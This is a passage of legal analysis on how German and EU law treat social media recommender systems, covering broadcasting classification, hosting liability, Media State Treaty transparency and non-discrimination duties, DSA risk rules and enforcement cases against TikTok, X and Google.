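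The distinction weakens when staff choose individual videos. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could push selected videos to a larger audience, a practice known internally as "heating", and that these videos accounted for about one to two percent of daily views. TikTok can hardly claim that it did not select those videos, though most of the service would still be a video-sharing platform.

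A feed that opens with a news summary written by the platform's own language model raises a different problem, because no user uploaded that text. Busch and Oster suggest considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content, with rules that account for how the AI systems affect the diversity and visibility of other offerings.

The state media authorities (die medienanstalten) are asking for new law. In *Stellungnahme der Medienanstalten zur Novellierung der Richtlinie über Audiovisuelle Mediendienste (AVMD-RL)* (2025), their position on the next revision of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, they ask for a wider definition of audiovisual media services because the present one leaves out some newer services. They also want the directive's rule on making general-interest media easy to find to cover online platforms and their recommender systems, but neither request treats ranking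 as broadcasting.

### Is ranking a kind of editing?

The case for reclassification starts from a feed's effect on its audience. Langensteiner's *The digital "militant democracy"* (2022) recounts how journalists, editors and publishers controlled access to information until search engines and social networks came between the source and the reader. In a May 2025 list of demands, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW (2025) attributes intermediaries' great influence on opinion to how they aggregate, select and present media content. The Constitutional Court's 1961 point about what a broadcaster leaves out also applies to feeds. Anyone may upload a video about a strike, but that right is of little use if the software shows the video to only twelve people.

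Supporters can also argue that automation should not remove responsibility. If a station manager let software fill the evening schedule, the station would still be responsible for the result. A platform's managers likewise decide what the ranking should achieve and can change it quickly. Nor does the constitution fix the treaty's definition of broadcasting. In a 1987 decision on Baden-Württemberg's media law, the Federal Constitutional Court held that no single definition of broadcasting could remain valid for all time. The states could therefore try to rewrite the definition in section 2 if EU law allowed it.

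The reply is that a platform does not choose its content as an editor does. According to the Universität Greifswald notes, social networks do not select content themselves but store information on a user's behalf and spread it publicly. The treaty, however, expressly describes intermediaries as selecting content. The two descriptions concern different stages, since users decide what to upload and the platform then decides who sees it. An editor has also usually watched an interview before airing it, whereas nobody at TikTok has watched most of what the feed shows.

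Busch and Oster (2026), in *Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt*, the legal opinion behind their recommendations, conclude that freedom of communication and the freedom to do business protect a platform's choice of algorithms and moderation rules. These rights mean that a diversity duty must be justified, but they do not rule it out, since private broadcasters have similar rights and are still subject to such a duty.

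The reply is right about the present law, because both the directive and the treaty provide for services that rank videos without editing them. The case for reclassification is much better as an argument for changing the law, but its weak point is the remedy. A legislature worried about ranking can attach a duty to ranking directly, whereas classifying feeds as broadcasting would introduce licensing and put the platform's protection from lawsuits at risk.

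### The hosting exemption

That protection is in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main regulation on online intermediaries. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content it stores at a user's request if it does not know about the content, or if it acts quickly to remove or block it after finding out. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge. If a user posts a defamatory video about a mayor on Monday and the mayor sends the platform a well-founded complaint on Wednesday, the platform owes no damages for Monday and Tuesday. If the video is still online two weeks later, Article 6 will probably no longer protect the platform.

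The Court of Justice of the European Union added the further condition that the provider must stay neutral and not play an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the content. This condition now appears in the DSA's recitals. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that eBay would play such a role if it helped sellers optimise the presentation of their offers or promoted those offers. Read broadly, this ruling could cover any recommender system.

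*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) made that reading hard to defend. The music producer Frank Peterson had sued YouTube and Google over unauthorised uploads, and the publisher Elsevier had sued Cyando, which ran the file-hosting service Uploaded, on similar grounds. The Court held that a platform does not acquire specific knowledge of illegal content merely because it indexes uploads automatically, offers a search function and recommends videos according to users' profiles or preferences. Knowing in general that some uploads are illegal is not enough either. The case concerned the older E-Commerce Directive, but the DSA's recitals repeat the passage on recommendations almost word for word.

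A platform therefore does not lose the exemption merely because it personalises its ranking. A duty to give political groups an adequate say would go further than the ranking the Court considered in 2021, because the platform would have to identify each group's posts and deliberately move some of them up. A person defamed in a promoted post could argue that this amounts to control over content. The platform could reply that it knew which party the post came from, but not that the post was unlawful. That reply fits the 2021 judgment well, because the Court considered whether a platform had specific knowledge of illegality, but the judgment does not settle the point.

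Legal status as an editor would weaken the platform's claim to the DSA's liability exemption, because under the recitals the exemption does not cover information developed under the provider's own editorial responsibility. The platform would not lose the exemption automatically, since the Audiovisual Media Services Directive provides that editorial responsibility does not necessarily imply legal liability, and a German state treaty cannot cut back an EU regulation. If the states declared TikTok a broadcaster, the exemption in Article 6 would still apply in principle, but claimants would have a new argument that TikTok plays an active role. Even if a platform lost the exemption, a claimant would still have to show that it broke some other law, such as defamation law.

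Since 2021 the Court has recognised other grounds on which platforms can be liable. In *Louboutin v Amazon* (2022), it held that Amazon may itself be using a trade mark in another seller's advertisement if the way it presents offers, for instance in a uniform style, leads customers to connect the product with Amazon. *Russmedia* (2025) concerned a Romanian website that carried an anonymous advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but the Court held that it shared responsibility for the personal data and could not use the hosting exemption to avoid its data-protection duties. Those duties included checking for such sensitive advertisements before publication.

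EU copyright law already links liability to curation explicitly, without turning platforms into editors. Since the 2019 Copyright Directive, large content-sharing services that organise and promote users' uploads for profit have been directly liable for them and cannot rely on the hosting exemption. They can avoid liability by making best efforts to obtain licences and to block works that rightholders have identified. In 2022 the Court upheld these rules against a Polish challenge, on the understanding that filters must not block lawful uploads.

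### The demand to abolish the exemption

Thorsten Schmiege, who heads the Bavarian media authority and chairs the conference of state media authority directors, wants to go further. *German Communications Watchdog Urges New Social Media 'Diversity Obligation'*, an article in The European Conservative, a magazine with a clear political line, quotes his demand to politicians in English: "It would be enough to abolish their liability privilege." He argues that companies that curate content and earn money from it must take more responsibility for it. The article also reports that he wants a legal "diversity obligation" for platforms such as X and TikTok.

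These demands address different problems. Liability gives a platform a reason to remove unlawful posts, but not to show a union's video next to an employer's, because a feed of lawful posts from one side breaks no law on defamation or copyright. Abolishing the liability exemption would therefore not create anything like the airtime duty. The states also could not abolish the exemption themselves, because only the EU legislature can amend the DSA.

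In October 2026 Schmiege applied the broadcasting model differently. He suggested that large providers should carry a large responsibility for diversity, as they do in broadcasting, and could meet it by producing media content or paying for it (Knauth, *TV-News*, 2026, drawing on dpa material). This would raise money for journalism but would not change how feeds are ranked.

Others want more liability for reasons unrelated to pluralism. In the Justizministerkonferenz's June 2026 resolution on extending platform liability, *Bessere Durchsetzung von Persönlichkeitsrechten im Netz*, Germany's justice ministers cite digital violence and sexualised deepfakes, which they believe platforms do too little to combat. Busch and Oster recommend narrowing the exemption because stricter liability could encourage platforms to make their services safer.

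At a debate in Frankfurt on 1 December, the media scholar Martin Andree also called for platforms to be liable for what they distribute. He said they currently do not have to answer for criminal content. That claim is too sweeping, because Article 6 stops protecting a platform that knows about such content and leaves it online. The media lawyer Georgios Gounalakis replied that full liability would kill the platforms' business model, according to *Medienwissenschaftler Andree* (2026), a report by epd medien, the Protestant press agency's media service. Gounalakis preferred to make editorial content more visible in feeds.

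Full liability could also reduce the range of opinion. Suppose users upload ten million posts a day, of which one in 10,000 is unlawful. A filter that catches 90 percent of unlawful posts but wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of lawful ones would remove 900 unlawful posts a day and about 50,000 lawful ones. These figures are invented, but a platform that is liable for every unlawful post it misses, and faces little penalty for blocking a lawful one, has good reason to accept such a ratio. Heated political posts would probably be wrongly blocked more often than holiday videos, because they more often contain accusations against named people.

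## What does German law already require of a platform's ranking?

Sections 91 to 96 of the treaty give large platforms two main duties. They must publish the central criteria by which they rank content, and they must not discriminate against journalistic-editorial offerings, meaning content produced and arranged to journalistic standards. Neither duty gives parties, unions or churches a say in what the feed shows. A platform could comply with both and still show most users almost nothing but one side's politics.

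### Which platforms the rules cover

*§ 91 Anwendungsbereich*, the treaty's section on scope, limits both duties to media intermediaries that average at least one million users a month in Germany over six months. It exempts services that specialise in content about goods or services and those for purely private or family use. A network with 700,000 monthly users for three months and 1.4 million for the next three averages 1.05 million, so the duties apply.

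The figure refers to unique users, so someone who opens the app forty times in a month counts once. If a regulator asks, a platform that claims to be below the threshold has a month to support its figures with evidence. In their response to die medienanstalten's consultation *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären* (2020), Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz of the Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, saw a weakness in relying on the platforms, which have the best figures but are also the companies that the rules regulate. An official counter built into the apps would be worse, because it would record what people use.

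The treaty covers any service aimed at users in Germany, even if the company is based in Dublin or Stockholm. The European Commission doubts that EU law allows this. In a legal opinion for the North Rhine-Westphalian regulator, however, the law professor Müller-Terpitz considers it lawful (*(Un-)Level Playing Field im Medienbereich*, 2025).

### What a platform must publish

*§ 93 Transparenz*, the treaty's section on transparency, requires a platform to publish the criteria that decide whether content gets onto the service and stays there. The platform must also publish the central criteria by which it aggregates, selects and presents content, their weight, and an explanation of how its algorithms work, in language users can understand.

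In their official reasons for the treaty, the states ruled out any duty to reveal the algorithm itself, trade secrets or details that would help people manipulate the results. For example, if a reply counts ten times as much as a like, the platform must make clear that replies matter far more, but it probably doesn't have to publish the exact ratio.

The state media authorities set out the details in an implementing statute, in force since 1 January 2025. Landesanstalt für Medien NRW's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2024) is North Rhine-Westphalia's version, and the other authorities adopted matching texts. Platforms must describe the goals they optimise the ranking for, the data they use, how much they personalise the results, and whether payments affect them. They must also disclose any special treatment of their own content or that of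 business partners. Users must be able to find this information in German, within two clicks and without logging in. Platforms must announce significant changes to the published criteria immediately and other changes at least every four months.

*Transparenz-FAQs für Medienintermediäre* (2025), guidance available from Baden-Württemberg's media authority, LFK, adds that a banner shown when the app opens is not enough, because it disappears once the user clicks it away. It recommends a permanent link with a concrete name, such as "So funktioniert das Ranking" (how the ranking works). A platform must also explain whether verifying an account changes how visible its posts are.

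Dreyer and Schulz point out that these disclosures serve two conflicting purposes. They should help ordinary users understand the feed, which calls for short and simple explanations. But the regulator also needs to compare the ranking with them to detect discrimination, which requires more detail. If a platform writes only that it shows "relevant" posts first, hardly any ranking would contradict that description.

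### Departing from the published criteria

*§ 94 Diskriminierungsfreiheit* bans discrimination only by intermediaries with a particularly high influence on how visible journalistic-editorial offerings are. It covers two forms of discrimination, the first of which occurs when a platform systematically departs from the criteria it has to publish, in favour of or against a particular offering, without an objective reason.

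Suppose a newspaper's post scores 0.34 under the platform's normal formula and a rival's post scores 0.2. If the platform secretly halves all of the newspaper's scores, the post falls to 0.17, below the rival's. The published criteria don't provide for this reduction, so the platform has departed from them.

A platform can't avoid the rule by publishing very little, because its ranking is judged against what it should have published. But the departure must be systematic, which depends on how long it lasts, how regularly it recurs and whether the platform planned it. A fault that engineers fix the next morning would probably not qualify. The implementing statute also gives examples of objective reasons for a departure: legal obligations, technical limits on display and protecting the service's integrity, for instance against spam. Even when such a reason exists, the regulator must weigh the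 interests on both sides in light of the treaty's aim of securing diversity of opinion.

Dreyer and Schulz thought this form was more realistic to prove than the other, since a sample of results can show that a platform isn't following its published criteria. They warned that the platform influences the test because it writes those criteria.

### Criteria that unfairly hinder an offering

In the second form of discrimination, a platform follows its own criteria but still discriminates if those criteria systematically and unfairly hinder offerings, directly or indirectly. For example, a rule that ranks public broadcasters lower hinders them directly, while a rule that favours videos under 30 seconds indirectly hinders a newspaper that publishes long articles.

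Under the statute, anything that makes an offering harder to access or find is a hindrance. Every ranking makes some offerings harder to find than others, so whether a ranking is lawful depends almost entirely on whether the hindrance is unfair. The regulator decides this by weighing the interests of everyone involved, with diversity of opinion in mind. Criteria that would each be acceptable alone can be unfair in combination.

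Neither form requires balance. Testing for the first means comparing a platform's conduct with the criteria it has to publish, and testing for the second means comparing the burden on an offering with the platform's reasons for imposing it. The official reasons for the treaty seem to go further, describing systematic discrimination as deliberately over- or under-representing certain offerings, for example because of their political leaning or because they are public or private.

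Dreyer and Schulz objected that an offering can be over-represented only relative to the share it ought to have, and that the law doesn't define that share. In their example, a platform that rewards journalistic quality may push down many outlets without discriminating against any particular one. Google had similarly argued to the states in 2018 that a search engine has to treat content unequally and that there is no workable standard for discrimination.

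The objection is right about the wording of section 94, but the states' example still makes sense as a rule about motives rather than quantities. A platform that demotes a newspaper for being left-wing treats it unfairly, whatever share of the feed the newspaper gets.

### A ranking that rewards outrage

Suppose a platform announces that it ranks posts higher if they provoke angry replies, because such posts keep people in the app longer, and it applies this rule to everyone. The platform passes the first test because it has disclosed the criterion, its weight and its purpose, and has not departed from them.

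The second test is harder. A regional newspaper that reports soberly on council meetings will lose visibility under this rule, which hinders it indirectly. The hindrance is also systematic, because the rule works the same way every day and by design. The newspaper could argue that this visibility helps finance its journalism, and that the rule pushes every outlet towards angrier headlines, which would narrow the diversity the treaty protects.

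The platform can rely on its freedom to do business, which, according to the official reasons, includes treating different kinds of content differently. Dreyer and Schulz add that users have a protected interest in seeing what their chosen service ranks as relevant to them. That interest is weaker here because someone who replies angrily to a post has not necessarily asked for more posts like it.

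A newspaper would probably lose its complaint if it merely ranked lower along with many others. If such a complaint succeeded, almost every engagement-based criterion would become suspect, and the states did not write the treaty as a ban on engagement ranking. The newspaper would have a better case if the ranking rule made sober reporting almost invisible and a milder version would have served the platform nearly as well. Even then, the platform would only have to reduce the hindrance, perhaps by giving anger less weight, and the new ranking could still favour one political side.

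### Who can complain

Under section 94, only the provider of the affected journalistic content can bring a complaint, or the operator of a media platform or user interface if the discrimination affects the bundles of journalistic content it offers. A reader who notices that a newspaper has disappeared from the feed cannot bring one.

Providers must give reasons and should submit evidence, such as a suitable study or an analysis of how easily users can find their content. If possible, they should also show that the platform has the required high influence, judged by its market position and use. Dreyer and Schulz expected lawsuits to fail because of this condition. Germans also get news from television, radio and print, so a study of all media might find that intermediaries do not have a particularly high influence on most people.

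An authority may act without a complaint only in obvious cases, which the statute defines as those where outsiders can clearly recognise the facts. The states limited the power because they did not want regulators to monitor compliance continuously. This limit suits a search engine that shows everybody the same box at the top of the page. In a personalised feed, nobody outside the company can see that the platform has halved a newspaper's scores, so the case is hardly ever obvious.

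Once a case is open, the statute lets the regulator demand all documents on the criteria, their weights and the algorithms, question the employees who set or changed them, require a sworn statement, and ask for contracts about the placement of content. If the regulator finds a breach, the platform must correct its service immediately and prove that it has done so.

These details took effect later than the treaty, which came into force in November 2020. The statute could take effect only once all fourteen media authorities had adopted matching versions. A drafting error initially prevented this, according to *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force* (Etteldorf, 2025).

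### What the regulators have enforced

The first discrimination case began within six weeks after the treaty took effect. Google had agreed with the Federal Ministry of Health to display content from the ministry's portal, gesund.bund.de, prominently in its search results. The media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) opened proceedings on its own initiative on 17 December 2020 (Etteldorf 2021, *State media authority initiates proceedings against Google for possible breach*).

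The media authorities decide such cases through a joint commission for licensing and supervision, the ZAK. In June 2021 the ZAK objected to the arrangement, according to its *Neue Vorschriften zur Diskriminierungsfreiheit* (2021). It also upheld a complaint from the publisher of the health site apotheken-umschau.de, the legal newsletter IRIS Merlin reported. By then a Munich court had stopped the arrangement under competition law, in a case brought by the health site NetDoktor.

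Lecture slides by Fuchs, who headed MA HSH at the time, show how the authority applied the second form of discrimination. Sites such as NetDoktor were hindered because they became less visible. The authority weighed Google's legitimate interest in developing its search engine against the financing of other health journalism and the treaty's commitment to diversity. It also considered whether the ministry had overstepped the limits on the State's own information work. That issue made the case unusual and would not arise for an ordinary engagement criterion.

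On the same day, the ZAK rejected complaints by four regional publishers about Google News Showcase, a product in which Google pays selected publishers for panels of their stories. Two of the first six cases therefore went against Google, and both concerned the same visible box.

The authorities have also pursued services over missing disclosures. In 2022 they criticised Google Search, YouTube and others, citing a study that included a survey of 3,000 users. Information on how the services worked was often hard to find and sometimes hard to understand, according to heise online's *State Media Treaty before ECJ*.

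The Berlin-Brandenburg authority went further with Spotify, which it classifies as an intermediary because it carries other companies' journalistic podcasts. In July 2024 it found that Spotify's apps for Android, iOS, Windows and macOS did not provide all the required information, and it gave the company four weeks to add what was missing. Spotify sued, and that December the administrative court in Berlin suspended the order, partly because the authority had taken two years to classify the service and so could hardly claim urgency, as heise online's *Spotify versus the media authorities* reports.

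The Verwaltungsgericht Berlin then paused the main proceedings in July 2025 and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law permits the German transparency rules at all (*Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing*, 2025). The court mentioned a similar lawsuit before the administrative court in Schleswig. According to MA HSH's *Jahresbericht 2024*, MA HSH was also in dispute with Meta over whether national or European law governs Meta's disclosures.

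No authority in these cases found that a social network's feed had discriminated against a news outlet. The North Rhine-Westphalian regulator, the Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, considers the rules clear enough and blames weak enforcement. In *Medienintermediäre in die Verantwortung nehmen* (2025), it asks for two additions to the treaty. Platforms should have to supply the information that shows whether they have discriminated, and regulators should be able to investigate suspected breaches on their own initiative. It argues that many outlets are unable or unwilling to complain.

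The regulator overstates the gap when it writes that authorities can act only on a complaint, since the Google case began without one. The implementing statute also obliges platforms to hand over information. The change would still matter, because a duty in the treaty itself would have a firmer legal basis than one in a statute written by the regulators, and an authority could investigate a feed without first showing that the breach was obvious.

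The regulator also asks whether the ban should cover influential content that is not journalistic. Its example is the suspicion that Elon Musk has favoured his own posts on X. If that is true, section 94 does not seem to cover it, because the ban protects journalistic-editorial offerings and not competing posts by individuals.

### A regional newspaper loses half its reach

Suppose a regional newspaper's posts reached 400,000 users of a large social network in March and only 200,000 in April, although it published as much as before. The newspaper can complain to the media authority and use its own statistics as initial evidence, but these show only the drop, not its cause.

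A comparison with other newspapers would help. If all of them lost about half their reach, the network has probably lowered the weight of news. If it announced that change, it did not commit the first form of discrimination, and the newspaper would have to argue that the new weight is unfair. If only this newspaper lost reach, a secret departure from the network's criteria becomes more likely, though its readers may also have stopped responding to its posts, which would lower its rank under the same criteria.

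The authority can ask for the documents and question the engineers. But Dreyer and Schulz point out that large platforms make small changes several times a day and test many versions of the ranking on different groups of users at once. The authority would need to know which version applied to the newspaper's posts at the time, and they thought this was practically impossible to reconstruct afterwards. If the newspaper wins anyway, the statute entitles it to a corrected ranking but does not mention compensation for April.

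### A political party loses half its reach

A party in the same position usually cannot use section 94, because campaign posts are not journalistic-editorial offerings. A party's newspaper might qualify, but only for its own content. Section 5 of the Parties Act does not help against a private company either. The party must therefore go to a civil court and rely on its contract with the network.

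Fundamental rights can influence how a court reads that contract. They bind the State directly, but German courts also consider them in disputes between private parties, especially when one side controls access to an important part of social life. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this idea in the case of a football fan whom a club had banned from stadiums. The court held that someone who opens a stadium to the general public may not exclude individuals without an objective reason, and must normally let them respond first.

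A year later, the far-right party Der III. Weg asked the same Court to intervene after Facebook classified a post as hate speech and blocked the party's account. The civil courts had already refused. On 22 May 2019, four days before the European election, the Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to reopen the account until the official result was known.

The Court did not decide whether the party had a right to the account. In urgent cases it compares the harm each possible mistake would cause. If it wrongly refused the order, the party would lose an important means of reaching voters just before an election, and that harm could not be undone afterwards. If it wrongly granted the order, Facebook would have to host an unwanted account for a short time.

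The Court expressly left open whether fundamental rights impose duties on social networks and, if so, which duties. It said the answer could depend on how dominant the network is, what kind of platform it is, how much users depend on it, and the interests of the operator and third parties. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, settled part of this in 2021. It held that Facebook may set rules stricter than the criminal law, but must tell users when it removes a post and normally give them a chance to respond before it blocks their account.

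All of these cases concern exclusion. The party that has lost half its reach still has its account, and anyone can visit its page. The party would have to argue that the network treats it worse than other parties without an objective reason, and it would have to gather most of the evidence itself because a civil claimant lacks the media authority's powers. The claim fails if every party's reach halved because the network now shows less politics, and it probably also fails if the party's followers respond less. The party would have its best chance if it could prove that the network deliberately lowered the party's scores, particularly during a campaign.

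### An ordinary user loses half their reach

A teacher who posts about local politics and now reaches 300 people instead of 600 has the fewest options. She can read the published criteria and may learn that the network now prefers video. The regulators' guidance lists individuals among the content providers who need this information to defend themselves against discrimination. But she cannot bring a complaint under section 94 unless her posts amount to a journalistic-editorial offering, as a regularly updated local news blog might.

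Like the party, she has a contract with the network, and a court could protect her against arbitrary treatment in much the same way. EU law may also entitle her to an explanation if the network demoted her posts for breaking its rules. If her posts score lower under criteria that apply to everyone, she has no claim to her old audience.

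## What does EU law require, and what room does it leave Germany?

EU law imposes no duty to give political groups airtime. Such duties come from national law, such as section 59 of the German treaty or France's rules on speaking time. The closest EU rule is Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act, which requires member states to ensure that public broadcasters offer their audiences a plurality of information and opinions. It names no groups and does not apply to private channels or platforms.

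The EU has no general power to legislate on the media. Busch and Oster read Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU as forbidding it to harmonise national rules that protect media diversity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects media pluralism. According to conference slides from the Institute of European Media Law, *Annual ERA/EMR Conference on European Media Law 2026* (2026), the Court of Justice treated pluralism as a self-standing element of that protection in a case about the Hungarian radio station Klubrádió. But the Charter gives the EU no new powers, so the EU bases its platform laws mainly on its power over the internal market. These laws may also protect pluralism, as long as they actually improve the conditions for cross-border trade.

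### What the DSA requires of a ranking

Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms, except those of small companies, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for the relative importance of those criteria. Section 93 of the German treaty requires much the same, and this overlap is one reason the German rule is now before the Court of Justice.

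Articles 34 and 35 apply only to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their service at least once a year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact. The risks include negative effects on media freedom and pluralism, civic discourse and elections. Platforms must examine how their recommender systems contribute to these risks and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include changing the ranking. The European Commission enforces these duties and can impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Independent auditors check compliance, and researchers can apply for data.

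Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what someone likes. The personalised version can remain the default, and the version without profiling may be just as lopsided. A common alternative is a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows. If a user follows one party that posts 20 times a day and another that posts five times, the first party fills four fifths of the party posts in that feed, however many votes each has won. A list of the most popular videos in Germany would favour whoever is already popular.

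### Reducing a risk and representing a group

Suppose a network of fake accounts raises one party's share of the political videos that users see from 12 to 30 percent shortly before an election. The platform deals with the manipulation by removing the accounts, and the share falls back to 12 percent. Under an airtime duty, the first questions would be whether 12 percent is adequate for that party and why trade unions account for only half a percent. Articles 34 and 35 do not expressly require the platform to answer either question.

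A platform can also reduce the risk by showing everyone less politics. If political content falls from 10 to 2 percent of the feed, a manipulated video probably reaches fewer people, but each political group loses on average four fifths of its exposure. The platform must consider freedom of expression when choosing measures, so a complete ban on politics is hard to defend. It still has far more freedom than a full-range television channel, which could not meet the airtime duty by dropping politics from its schedule.

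The two duties overlap in extreme cases. If a recommender system made one party almost invisible throughout a campaign, the Commission could treat this as a risk to civic discourse or the election. Busch and Oster accept that discrimination under the German treaty can also be a systemic risk under the DSA. Even then, the party would have no claim to a particular share of the feed. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that platforms give users meaningful control over their feeds, with due regard to media diversity, but the guidelines do not define diversity as a share for each group.

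### The Commission's cases against TikTok and X

The Commission's best-known election case began in Romania. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, won the first round of the presidential election. The Romanian Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, partly because of intelligence findings about Russian influence operations (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*). Eleven days later, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok.

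According to *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, a Commission announcement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, the case covers TikTok's policies on political advertising and the risk that others manipulate its recommender system through coordinated fake activity. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. The case therefore does not address whether each candidate received a fair share of views.

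The case was still open on 8 October 2026, when the Commission was requesting more evidence from TikTok. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the aim was to make sure the result reflected the voters' choice, not to decide who should win, and that other European elections could supply further evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks that targeted Romanians in 2024.

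Romania repeated the election in May 2025, so any decision will come too late for both votes. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy". Part of the delay is hard to avoid. Albert distinguishes the slow work of analysing systemic risks and setting standards from the rushed response to a political crisis, and the Romanian case required both at once.

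The Commission has gone further on mental health. On 6 November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA because, when users show interest in subjects such as sadness or body image, the feed recommends more of the same. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* criticises the company's risk assessment and countermeasures. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok can still respond before a final decision.

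This finding shows that the Commission is willing to use the risk rules against the basic design of a feed. Political balance would be harder to enforce this way, because the Commission would need some idea of how much exposure is enough before it could object that a party gets too little. It can argue that endless videos about self-harm are bad for a vulnerable user without saying what the ideal number would be.

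The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and extended them in January 2026 to the risks of X's recommender system, including the switch to an AI system based on Grok. One issue is whether X properly assessed the change before launching it. The 120 million euro fine the Commission imposed on X in December 2025 concerned verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

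When it extended the case, the Commission also began investigating the Grok chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, still treated that investigation as unfinished on 3 December. The Commission does not seem to have announced a finding on the Grok-based feed either.

### A German court and TikTok's hidden switch

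A Bavarian consumer association got a faster result with a much narrower lawsuit. On 18 March 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg ordered TikTok to change how its website offers the feed without profiling. Website users had to right-click on a video, choose "Feeds verwalten" (manage feeds) and turn off a switch that was on by default. The option was missing from both the visible three-dot menu on each video and the account settings. According to OLG Bamberg's *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), the association at first believed that the website offered no feed without profiling.

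TikTok argued that Article 38 regulates the market and does not protect consumers, and that only the Commission may supervise the special duties of very large platforms. The court rejected both arguments and held that a consumer association can sue alongside the public regulators. It also held that the option must be directly and easily accessible. The order covers the website but not the app, and TikTok faces a penalty of up to 250,000 euros for each breach. The ruling may not be final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The association can still enforce it provisionally if it provides security of 12,000 euros.

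A court in Amsterdam had ordered Meta in October 2025 to improve the equivalent option on Facebook and Instagram. Judges can apply Article 38 fairly easily because they can check whether a button exists and count the clicks it takes to find it. They would have much more trouble deciding whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to pluralism.

In *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026), a judgment of 29 July, OLG Bamberg held that the duty to disclose a recommender system's main parameters also protects consumers. An association could therefore now challenge a vague explanation of how a platform ranks content. TikTok, for instance, lists user interactions, content data and user data as its three most important factors. Those categories cover nearly everything a recommender system can use, so a party could not learn from the list alone why its videos had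 lost reach.

### What the Media Freedom Act adds

Most of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) has applied since August 2025. Its Article 18 protects media companies on very large platforms. For example, a platform that wants to demote a newspaper's video for allegedly breaking its rules on violence must first explain its reasons and normally allow 24 hours for a reply. This applies only if the newspaper has declared itself a media provider and the platform has accepted the declaration. The platform does not have to wait if it is acting against illegal content or reducing a systemic risk under the DSA.

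Article 18 does not help a newspaper whose posts the recommender ranks low, because the platform has not accused it of breaking any rules. It also does little for parties, because a campaign account is not a media service. A provider that wants the safeguard must declare that it is editorially independent of political parties, which a party's own newspaper would struggle to do.

Article 20, which will apply from May 2027, gives people the right to change the default settings of devices and interfaces they use to reach television and radio programmes. Someone who buys a smart TV could move a regional broadcaster ahead of a streaming service on the start screen. The wording fits such start screens much better than a social media feed. Even if it covered feeds, a right to rearrange what one sees would not create a duty to show people views they have not chosen.

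Article 22 requires member states to examine whether a media merger could harm pluralism and editorial independence. The assessment must consider the online environment, which goes beyond the German treaty's focus on television audience shares. If a large platform bought a German television group, the authorities would have to assess their combined influence on public opinion. Article 22 would not apply if the platform gained the same influence through its own growth. Busch and Oster point out in *Legal Responsibility of Digital Intermediaries for Content and Media Pluralism*, the English summary of their opinion, that the German states still have to write the rule into their own law.

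The two professors also doubt that the EU had the power to adopt Article 22, because it protects pluralism without requiring any link to the internal market. Hungary has asked the Court of Justice to annul parts of the act, partly for lack of a proper legal basis, according to Liberties (2026), a civil-liberties network that supports the act. A Hungarian victory would help the German states by confirming that pluralism is mainly a national matter. If the Court upholds the whole act, the states will find it harder to argue that the EU has no say in pluralism.

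For now, the EMFA leaves national diversity rules for platforms largely unchanged. In Busch and Oster's view, Germany may not enact its own version of Article 18, which they regard as a procedural rule on removing media content. It may still adopt other measures to secure diversity on platforms.

### The country-of-origin principle

The main legal obstacle for Germany is the country-of-origin principle in Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which an online service follows the rules of the member state where it is established. Other member states may not restrict the service for reasons within the "coordinated field", a broad area that includes rules on a provider's conduct and on the quality and content of its service. TikTok, Meta, Google and X run their EU services from Ireland, so Germany can regulate a network based in Munich much more freely than it can regulate them.

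Article 3(4) allows exceptions against "a given" service on grounds such as public policy, public security or consumer protection. Except in urgent cases, the state must first notify the Commission and ask the home country to act. Austria tested the limits of this exception with a 2021 law requiring large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to set up procedures for reporting illegal content. Google, Meta and TikTok objected to the law.

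In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice sided with the companies, holding that Article 3(4) does not cover general and abstract rules that apply to a whole category of services without distinction. Such rules cannot bind providers from other member states, even if their aim is legitimate. In May 2024, the Court applied the same reasoning to Italian rules that required companies such as Airbnb and Amazon to register and report business information. Advocate General Szpunar again interpreted the coordinated field broadly in September 2025, taking it to include French rules on age checks for pornographic websites and on driver-assistance apps, according to SCL's *Advocate General issues opinion on country of origin principle* (2025).

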